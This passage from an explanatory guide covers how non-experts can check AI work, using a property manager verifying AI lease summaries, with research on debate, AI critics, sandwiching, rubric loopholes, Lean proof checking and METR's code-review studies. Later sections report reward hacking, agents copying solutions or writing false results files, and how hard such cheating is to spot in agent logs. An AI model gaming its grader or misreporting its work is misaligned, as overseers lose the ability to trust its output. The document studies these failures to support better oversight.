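| Opening the cited clause or source | Invented references, misquoted figures | Omissions, and real sources that are the wrong ones to rely on |
| Recomputing figures | Arithmetic mistakes | Correct sums done on the wrong inputs |
| Running the result | Crashes and absurd values | Rare cases nobody tried, and poor code that passes its tests |
| Repeating the request in altered form | Answers that depend on wording or luck | Mistakes the model makes every time |
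| Comparing independent models | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes the models share |
| Planting known errors | A reviewer who overlooks that kind of error | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |

Suppose a summary gives the first year's rent as £40,000, rising by 3% a year. The manager can confirm that compound growth makes it £45,020 in year five. But if the lease adds 3% of the original rent each year, the right figure is £44,800, and she can't learn by recomputing which method the lease uses. She can't test a summary by running it, but if the AI turns all the summaries into a calendar of dates on which tenants may leave, she can test the calendar on leases she knows well.

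A non-specialist learns more from repeating a request if she changes it. She might ask for a lease summary, then ask separately whether a tenant with an unpaid bill can leave in year five. If the summary mentions no condition and the separate answer is no, she can tell without knowing any law that at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. Repeating the identical request exposes only intermittent errors. If the AI omits the payment condition 80% of the time, five runs have a 67% chance of including it at least once. If it always omits the condition, more runs won't reveal the omission.

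The manager can also test the AI on an altered lease. The lawyer's specific criteria show where the conditions are in a dozen leases, so she can delete the payment condition from a copy of one and have the AI summarise the copy. If the summary still mentions that condition, the AI is writing what leases usually contain instead of what this one contains.

Two models from different developers can give her a rough count of what both have missed, as well as disagreements to pass to the lawyer. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose each model lists every condition on the right to leave in the 75 leases with a break clause. One lists $n_1 = 120$, the other lists $n_2 = 110$, and $m = 100$ are on both lists. The other model found 100 of the first model's 120, or 83%. If it finds 83% of all conditions, the total is

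$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{120 \times 110}{100} = 132$$

The two lists contain 130 different conditions, so there are probably about two more that both models missed. This estimate assumes that the models miss conditions independently, but both will tend to overlook the same obscure schedules, so the true number is probably higher.

Planting errors in the work tests how well a reviewer finds them. The manager could take 20 summaries that the lawyer has passed, remove a condition from each, mix them with ordinary summaries and give them all to the AI judge. If the judge notices 12 of the 20 omissions, it catches about 60% of such errors. If it has also found nine real omissions in the ordinary summaries, those summaries probably contain about 9 / 0.6 = 15 in all, six of them still unnoticed. But a planted error may be easier to find than a real one, as when a summary still refers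 to "these conditions" after the manager has deleted the only one, so it is safer to have the lawyer plant a few.

### How much a few random checks can establish

The value of a spot check depends on how a fault would appear. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who must decide whether to accept a claim that an AI has argued for, when the person couldn't have produced the argument. They count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers. The AI's clarifications may suggest what to check next, but they aren't evidence.

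In their example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. The schedule must meet $J$ requirements, such as one speaker never being in two rooms at once, and the organiser checks one at random against fixed records. If $k$ requirements are broken, the chance that $T$ such checks all pass is

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{J}\right)^T$$

If someone makes ten random checks against a list of 50 requirements, a schedule that breaks ten requirements passes 11% of the time, and a schedule that breaks only one passes 82% of the time. A missing lease condition is similarly easy to overlook. If it is on one page of a 60-page lease, ten random pages have a one in six chance of including it, and the manager would still have to recognise it.

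A few checks can be enough when each one has a good chance of detecting an error anywhere in the work. No such check is known for contracts, but there is one for the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers). The checker multiplies the claimed product by a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies the two original matrices by the same list in turn, and compares the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, wherever the mistake is, so five tests with new random lists reduce the chance of missing it to about 3% at most.

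More checks also mean more chances to reject good work by mistake. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects the work after one failed check, a correct schedule could pass ten checks only 82% of the time and thirty checks only 55% of the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc therefore recommend considering both the risk of accepting bad work and the risk of rejecting good work when choosing the length of a review.

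### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, even people who can't understand a proof can use a program to check it. A proof assistant such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof written in a formal language and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct.

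*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark that asks AI models to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A program called Comparator confirms that the submitted theorem is identical to a trusted copy, that the AI hasn't redefined any term or added an assumption, and that Lean's core accepts the whole proof. A user has to trust only that core, Comparator and the sealed environment it runs in.

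But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is what mathematicians meant. Erdős problem 728 is about how large $a + b - n$ can be when $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, where $a!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $a$. Taken literally, the problem has a trivial answer. If $b = n$, both products equal $a!\,n!$, so the first always divides the second, and $a + b - n$ equals $a$, which can be any size. Lean would accept a proof of this trivial answer. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, explains that such answers have to be excluded, for example by keeping $a$ and $b$ below a fixed fraction of $n$. The AI proof that resolved the problem includes such a limit.

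Another case from 2026 depended on the meaning of "density", roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets this share does not approach a fixed value as one counts higher, so mathematicians also use upper and lower density. An AI system disproved part of Erdős problem 741 for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. Both proofs are valid, but a mathematician has to decide which version Erdős meant.

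A formal statement can also contain an assumption that an outsider would miss. In May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence told the mathematician Kevin Buzzard that its system had translated into Lean an AI-written paper that gave a counterexample to an Erdős conjecture. Buzzard and his colleague Thomas Browning read the translation. Buzzard recounts in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that the translation proved that the counterexample follows from a profound theorem of number theory. Relying on an established theorem is legitimate, but Lean had not checked the theorem itself.

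Mistakes in formal statements are common enough to need regular correction. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in which contributors have fixed 291 that didn't match the intended mathematics. Its reviewers need to know both Lean and the relevant field. They also have AI systems try to prove and disprove the statements, and the successes mostly reveal wrongly written statements. But *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that a person reviewed all 44 conjectures resolved by one AI system and found no errors in the statements.

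Translating an argument can hide a fault in it. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that uses Lean to check students' proofs. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the AI had corrected the student's mistake while translating it, because Lean wouldn't accept the faulty version. An AI that rewrites a lease summary before checking it could similarly repair an omission and then report no fault.

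Formal checking still saves experts a lot of work. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used a statement that Formal Conjectures had already published, changing only notation and similar details. Experts could examine that statement before anyone had a proof to defend. The lawyer does something similar when she writes specific criteria before seeing a summary, but no program can then confirm that the rest of the summary is right.

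Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem is worth proving. In a February 2026 discussion of AI solutions to Erdős problems, a member of the Lean community pointed out that formal checking could separate 137 fundamentally flawed solutions from 63 technically correct ones, but was much less help in deciding which were interesting.

### An AI critic

Since no program can verify a lease summary, the manager could have a second AI check the summary against the lease and list its faults. The list might help her judge the summary better, or she might simply take the list on trust as well.

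Sandwiching is a way to test procedures for checking work one cannot assess directly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trace it to Ajeya Cotra in 2021 and to Bowman and colleagues, who formalised it in 2022. The name comes from the model's position between a non-expert, who is less able, and an expert, who is more able and has the answer. The non-expert may question the model or use any other procedure, but she can't consult the expert. Researchers then compare her answers with the expert's. If they match, the procedure may also help where no expert is available.

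Earlier studies found that critiques written by a model help people notice flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques also report problems that don't exist. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solver's defense of its own work.

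The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly by lowering the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic said without checking it. This plausibly explains why the critic didn't help there, but five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

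Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The manager can therefore ask for one critique that gives a clause number and a short quotation for every fault, then check each one against the lease. A critic that knows more about leases than she does could point her to the missing condition. As with the AI judge, she learns much less from a clean report than from a reported fault.

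### Debate and the single advocate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Non-experts chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, the false one about half the time.

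| Share of correct choices | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, after a single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group vote weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After a debate, people corrected more wrong beliefs than they abandoned right ones, and the change was statistically significant. Hearing a single advocate made them more confident but no more accurate. This makes sense, because the advocate was wrong half the time, so anyone who simply believed it would be right half the time. A non-specialist who asks one AI to defend its own work is in much the same position, except that she doesn't know how often it is wrong.

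The experiment is weaker evidence that debate makes lay people good judges. The percentages are consistent with about 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in the single-advocate condition. With 92 people, the debate group's final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. That group also started well below 50%, and people who were guessing would tend to score closer to 50% on a second try. The two conditions' final scores differ by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15.

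Participants were more often right when they were confident, though. Among participants who read debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of all choices were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75 out of 100 confidence. The manager could act on the verdicts she is sure of after hearing both sides and send the others to the lawyer. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy.

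Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and many of these facts were probably in the AI judges' training data. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they did so more often when their own answer was right than when it was wrong.

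### Debate in training and cooperation between models

Developers can also use debate while training a model. In a common method, an AI judge scores the model's answers and training favours high-scoring answers. The model can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its scores rise while its answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version the judge saw only the solution, and in the other it also saw a critic's objections. The critic earned a reward whenever the judge rejected the solution.

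Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as training continued. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy held up for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)). The stability is probably more important than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

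The critic needed a strict word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues found that limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated points. The manager risks the same problem on a smaller scale if she keeps rewriting her instructions until the AI judge passes more summaries. The summaries may pass only because the judge misses their faults, so she needs fresh verdicts from the lawyer to tell whether they have improved.

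Debaters have a reason to win even when they are wrong, so Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models cooperate instead of debating. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could change its answer. A weaker AI judge chose the correct answer 62.1% of the time after this process, compared with 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% after reading independent advice from both models.

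This result depends almost entirely on the two advisers. They nearly always reached agreement, and the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607 in the adoption figures that Jiang and colleagues report. The judge therefore accepted wrong answers when the advisers agreed on them. Always following the better model's original answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, though a judge might not know which model was better. Cooperation also did worse than independent advice with one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (56.5% against 59.3%).

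The manager should therefore save each model's answer before either model is shown the other's. Agreement at that stage is some evidence that the answer is correct, but agreement after a discussion may only mean that one model's argument changed the other's answer.

### Known answers and hidden texts

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers. In some of the most encouraging earlier ones, the debaters could read a long passage, but the judge saw only what they quoted. Debate beat a single advocate in that setup, but Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the benefit must have come from having someone find the relevant lines. When researchers hid nothing from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

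Checking professional work rarely means choosing between two statements, one of which is true. A lease summary may have several faults or none, and two lawyers may disagree about which ones matter. A ready-made question also identifies what to check, which is part of the expert's job. Once someone asks the manager whether the tenant may leave freely or only after paying every sum due, she knows about the condition she would otherwise have missed.

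Researchers use known answers because they couldn't otherwise measure whether the judge was right. Kenton and colleagues kept the answers out of their debate training and used them only to measure the results. The measurements are therefore sound, but they don't show that the same methods would work on a contract. Elasky and colleagues regard that kind of transfer as an untested hypothesis.

The objection about hidden texts is weaker in the manager's case. She has the whole lease, but she hasn't read all of it and wouldn't recognise everything that matters. A critic that quotes the schedule gives her information she lacks, much as the debaters did when they quoted the hidden passage. The older experiments may therefore be closer to her situation than those in which the judge has read and understood everything.

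People can also divide open-ended work into narrow questions with definite answers, such as whether any page of a lease restricts the tenant's right to leave. This helps, but someone has to choose the questions, and combining small judgements doesn't always produce a sound overall judgement. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite an experiment in which each person judged a single step of an argument. Their judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

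The manager can use the sandwiching design to settle part of the question for her own leases, because the lawyer's test verdicts already provide an answer key. She can test a critic the same way as the AI judge's reasons, by judging some summaries alone and others with the critic's help. If she catches two of ten bad summaries alone and seven of ten with help, the critic is probably worth using. Ten of each is a small sample, so she could repeat the test with summaries from which the lawyer has deliberately removed details.

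## Work that passes the checks and is still poor

Even after all these checks, the manager will accept some summaries that a property lawyer would reject. Researchers have measured such false passes most carefully in programming, where automated tests check the code and experienced developers then decide whether to use it.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent changes the code to fix a problem, and an automated grader tests the result. In an actual project, a maintainer would also read the change before merging it into the software. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported how often maintainers would merge AI changes that had passed the tests.

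METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed, and 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. It didn't tell them which were which. For each change, it asked them to accept it or request more work, as they normally would, and to give their main reason.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although their projects had merged all of them. They rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of these refusals were probably close calls. METR adjusts for the 68% rate by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

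The adjustment is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen formula, which also corrects an AI judge's pass rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.34 + 1 - 1}{1 + 0.68 - 1} = 0.50$$

The estimate that about half of the changes are good is rough. It assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good changes ($q_1$) and reject every bad one ($q_0 = 1$). If they also accepted 10% of the bad ones, only about 41% of the changes would be good. The 68% comes from only 47 human changes, so the true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But before any adjustment, maintainers accepted only a third to a half of the AI changes that had passed the checks, which is below the low end of the range for human changes.

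Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The faults were less serious in later models. Claude Opus 4 passed review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. METR found much the same gap when it counted as passing every change the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, so fussiness about style alone probably doesn't explain it.

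Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and METR doesn't appear to have repeated the study since, so current models may do better.

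METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, shows what the tests missed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. METR staff then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and considered none ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults. These faults were about as common in the changes that had failed, so passing the tests gave little information about them, though four changes is a very small sample. METR estimated that fixing the four would take an average of 26 minutes each, compared with 1.3 hours per task for the original human work.

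Time spent fixing AI output may help explain why experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in an experiment METR ran in early 2025. By February 2026, METR (2026) believed AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier.

### Tests that reject good work

A test can also fail work that an expert would accept. This seemed rare in METR's March study. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. But METR hadn't chosen those changes at random, and people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests.

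OpenAI found many more faults in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, 731 of them public. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

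An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27% of the set). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken (34%). Neither review covered the tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so there may be more broken tasks.

Some tests rejected working code because it lacked a detail that wasn't in the instructions. Some instructions were incomplete or misleading. Other tests checked too little and accepted unfinished work. The engineers reported this last fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Although the engineers tended to report more faults per task, the difference suggests that AI reviewers may overlook what a test leaves out.

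The leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must then have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, so its score partly measures something other than good programming.

The manager's rubric could be too strict in the same way. If a criterion requires the words "break clause", a summary that explains the tenant's "right to leave early" will fail, even though her colleagues may find it clearer. She should suspect the criterion if summaries from several AI systems all fail it. The lawyer can then read two or three of them and decide whether to change the criterion.

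### A missing criterion

The simplest reason for a false pass is that no criterion covers the fault. In an example from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The AI-written rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The lease summary that omits the payment condition would pass the manager's own six criteria for the same reason.

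She can look for missing criteria without knowing any law. She takes two summaries of the same lease that both got full marks and underlines every fact that appears in only one. For each fact, she asks which criterion covers it. If none does, the fact may be unimportant, or the rubric may lack a criterion. The lawyer can go through a list of the uncovered facts in a few minutes and say which ones matter.

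Comparing two summaries can't reveal a condition that both leave out. The comparison works better if the summaries come from different models, and better still if a lawyer wrote one of them.

### A criterion met only in words

Sometimes a rubric includes the right criterion, but an output can satisfy it without doing what the rubric's writer intended. In another example from *Rubric Armor*, a rubric requires an answer to define "convergence" but doesn't state what a correct definition contains. An answer with a wrong definition therefore gets full marks.

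Suppose the manager's rubric includes "States whether the tenant's right to leave is conditional". A summary that reads "The tenant's right to leave early is subject to conditions" meets this criterion but tells her colleagues almost nothing. Wording that repeats the rubric may be a sign of this problem. A better test is whether the manager could use the summary to tell a tenant what he must do before leaving. If she would have to open the lease, the criterion is too weak, and the lawyer should write the actual condition into it.

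RubricArmor, the program that Yang and Zhang's team built, searches for such weaknesses automatically. One AI agent writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. A separate judge confirms that the fault is real, and another agent rewrites the rubric. The program keeps the new version only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. It then looks for another weakness, for up to seven rounds.

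Across nine sets of paired answers, rubrics written directly by a model identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for RubricArmor's rubrics. The improvement came mostly from better criteria rather than more of them, since the average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking agent described possible faults without writing out bad answers.

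The manager can copy this method by giving an AI her rubric and a lease and asking for a summary that passes every criterion but would mislead her colleagues. If it succeeds, she can show the lawyer a specific weakness in the rubric. But the AI can exploit only faults it can detect, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a mistaken quality judge can introduce errors into the rubric. She should therefore get the lawyer's approval before changing any legal criterion.

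### Quality that no single criterion captures

A summary can meet every criterion and still be badly proportioned. If a lease summary gives every clause one line, the tenant's right to leave gets no more space than the rule about window boxes. A colleague could easily miss the clause that matters, even though each line is accurate.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Meta researchers Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in academic writing. They removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from each of a set of well-regarded computer-science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 wrote a replacement of about the same length, and the same two models judged it against the original. The models preferred the AI's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for the task, the AI's section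 scored higher every time.

The first rubrics were long lists of the paper's claims, methods and results. Under them, a section gained points for summarising the whole paper, and the human author's section lost points for deliberate omissions. JudgmentBench's legal rubrics may have had a similar weakness, since many of their criteria were about completeness.

Li and colleagues used the experts' originals to correct the rubrics. A model repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the originals scored higher than the AI's versions. On papers it hadn't used for the revisions, the originals went from 4.2 points behind to 2.8 points ahead. The new criteria rewarded selecting material well and keeping to the section's purpose. The revised rubrics still needed a capable judge. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, continued to prefer AI writing to human stories and Wikipedia articles even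 when using them.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B to write sections that scored well on such rubrics. In blind comparisons, they preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on story continuations. These 38 judgements, all made by the researchers, are the only human evidence in the study. They support the claim that the training improved a fairly weak model, but none was a comparison between AI writing and an expert's original. The researchers assumed that the originals were better, which is plausible for carefully selected papers but might not be true of every section.

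AI judges may agree with one another on a preference that experts don't share. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compared two ways of having an AI analyse collections of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy, one using a series of structured prompts and the other a single request. Judges built on models from three developers all favoured the structured method, but four domain experts, who didn't know which method had produced which analysis, were split.

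The manager can test her rubric on work she has reason to trust. If the lawyer or an experienced colleague has written ten lease summaries, the manager can score them alongside the AI's summaries of the same leases. If the AI's summaries score higher, they may be better, or the rubric may measure the wrong things. The lawyer can determine which by reading three or four pairs without knowing who wrote each summary.

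It is also a sign that summaries are poor as a whole when colleagues go back to the lease for facts already in the summary, or when the summaries get longer every time someone adds a criterion. Recording one overall verdict before filling in the checklist helps, as does writing a few criteria about what a summary should leave out.

### Tacit knowledge

Some of what experts look for never gets into a rubric because they can't fully describe it. The maintainers in METR's March study could give a broad reason for refusing a change, but they also refused nearly a third of the human-written changes while rating most of them almost finished. METR takes this as a sign that subjective judgement affects the last stage of the decision. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, found that judgements of "slop" are partly subjective but related to underlying qualities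 of the text. An expert's unexplained dislike may be a matter of taste, but it is worth following up.

If the lawyer keeps changing summaries that already have full marks, she may be relying on tacit knowledge. Asking her for a rule each time may not help, because the one she gives might not match what she does. Saving each edited summary next to the AI's version is easier. After ten or so, the manager may see a pattern, such as the lawyer always moving deadlines to the top. If no pattern appears, the manager can still give the AI a few of the pairs as examples.

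The lawyer should also time her edits, much as METR's August study estimated how long the code would take to repair. Editing time measures quality without a list of criteria. If she takes 15 minutes to correct a summary that she could write in 30, the AI has saved her half the time, whatever the summary scored. If scores rise for months but editing time stays the same, the rubric is probably missing something she cares about.

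### Systems optimised against the check

False passes are more likely when a system has learned to exploit its grader's mistakes, as in reward hacking. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* cites research by Bharadwaj and colleagues in which the models that score answers during training gave too much weight to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

AI agents can also cheat on a task, sometimes by finding the answer. In METR's August study, the agent couldn't see the tests, but in several runs it found the human solution online. METR excluded those runs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

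Cheating by an AI agent is hard to catch by reading a record of its work. Li and colleagues collected 169 records of AI agents cheating in machine-learning research, for example by writing a false results file or training on the test data. In 128 of them, the researchers had used an AI to insert the cheating, so they knew where it was. The typical record was about a million characters long and had 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat. Of the eight AI models that tried to identify the cheating commands, the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that falls when a model misses cheats or flags legitimate commands.

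Removing the opportunity to cheat is easier. In early trials, the same researchers found that agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it, so the manager should include a sentence such as "If you can't find a clause number, write 'not found' and don't guess". She should also store the lawyer's criteria for the twelve test leases where the agent can't open them, and use a separate system for scoring. The AI can still have the general criterion about stating every condition, because following it is part of doing the job well, but it shouldn't have the expected answers.

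A system too closely adapted to a test usually does worse on new cases. To check for this, the lawyer can write specific criteria for two or three new leases every year. If the AI meets 95% of the criteria for the old leases and 70% for the new ones, the old score is probably too high, though the new leases may be harder. The lawyer can usually tell which explanation is right by looking at what the AI missed.

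### Reviewing work that has already passed

These remedies depend on someone finding the false passes, so the lawyer should regularly read summaries that have passed every check. METR's March study is a good model for these reviews. The manager should ask whether the lawyer would let a client rely on each summary and, if not, what the main reason is. She shouldn't ask whether the summary meets the rubric, because the rubric is part of what she is testing. The lawyer should answer before seeing any scores.

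It also helps to include a few summaries written by another lawyer without telling the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer accepts 12 of 20 AI summaries (60%) and 8 of 10 human ones (80%). METR's adjustment divides the first rate by the second, which gives the AI a score of 75%. The figure is rough with so few summaries, but it keeps the manager from blaming the AI for all of the reviewer's strictness. She still has to correct any serious fault the reviewer finds, even if lawyers sometimes make the same mistake.

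How often to hold reviews depends on how many faulty summaries the manager can tolerate before someone notices. Suppose 30 new summaries pass the checks each month and a new kind of fault, perhaps from a model update, affects a share $f$ of them. If the lawyer reads $n$ at random each month and recognises the fault, the average number of monthly reviews needed to find it is

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-f)^n}$$

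With $f$ at 10% and 20 minutes for each summary, the manager can expect roughly the following:

| Summaries read each month | Lawyer's time each month | Reviews needed on average | Faulty summaries accepted by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2.4 | 7 |
| 10 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1.1 | 3 |

Checking ten summaries a month instead of five takes the lawyer another 100 minutes and prevents two or three faulty summaries from being missed before the lawyer finds the fault. Checking twenty instead of ten takes another 200 minutes and prevents only about one more. If the fault could make the landlord lose a tenant, even checking twenty may be worth the time. For minor faults, checking five a month is probably enough.

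When the lawyer finds a false pass, the manager should recheck the summaries she has already accepted, because others may have the same fault. If the lawyer can state the fault as a specific criterion, the manager or the AI judge can do most of the searching. Otherwise the lawyer has to reread the older summaries herself, starting with the leases where a mistake would cost the most.
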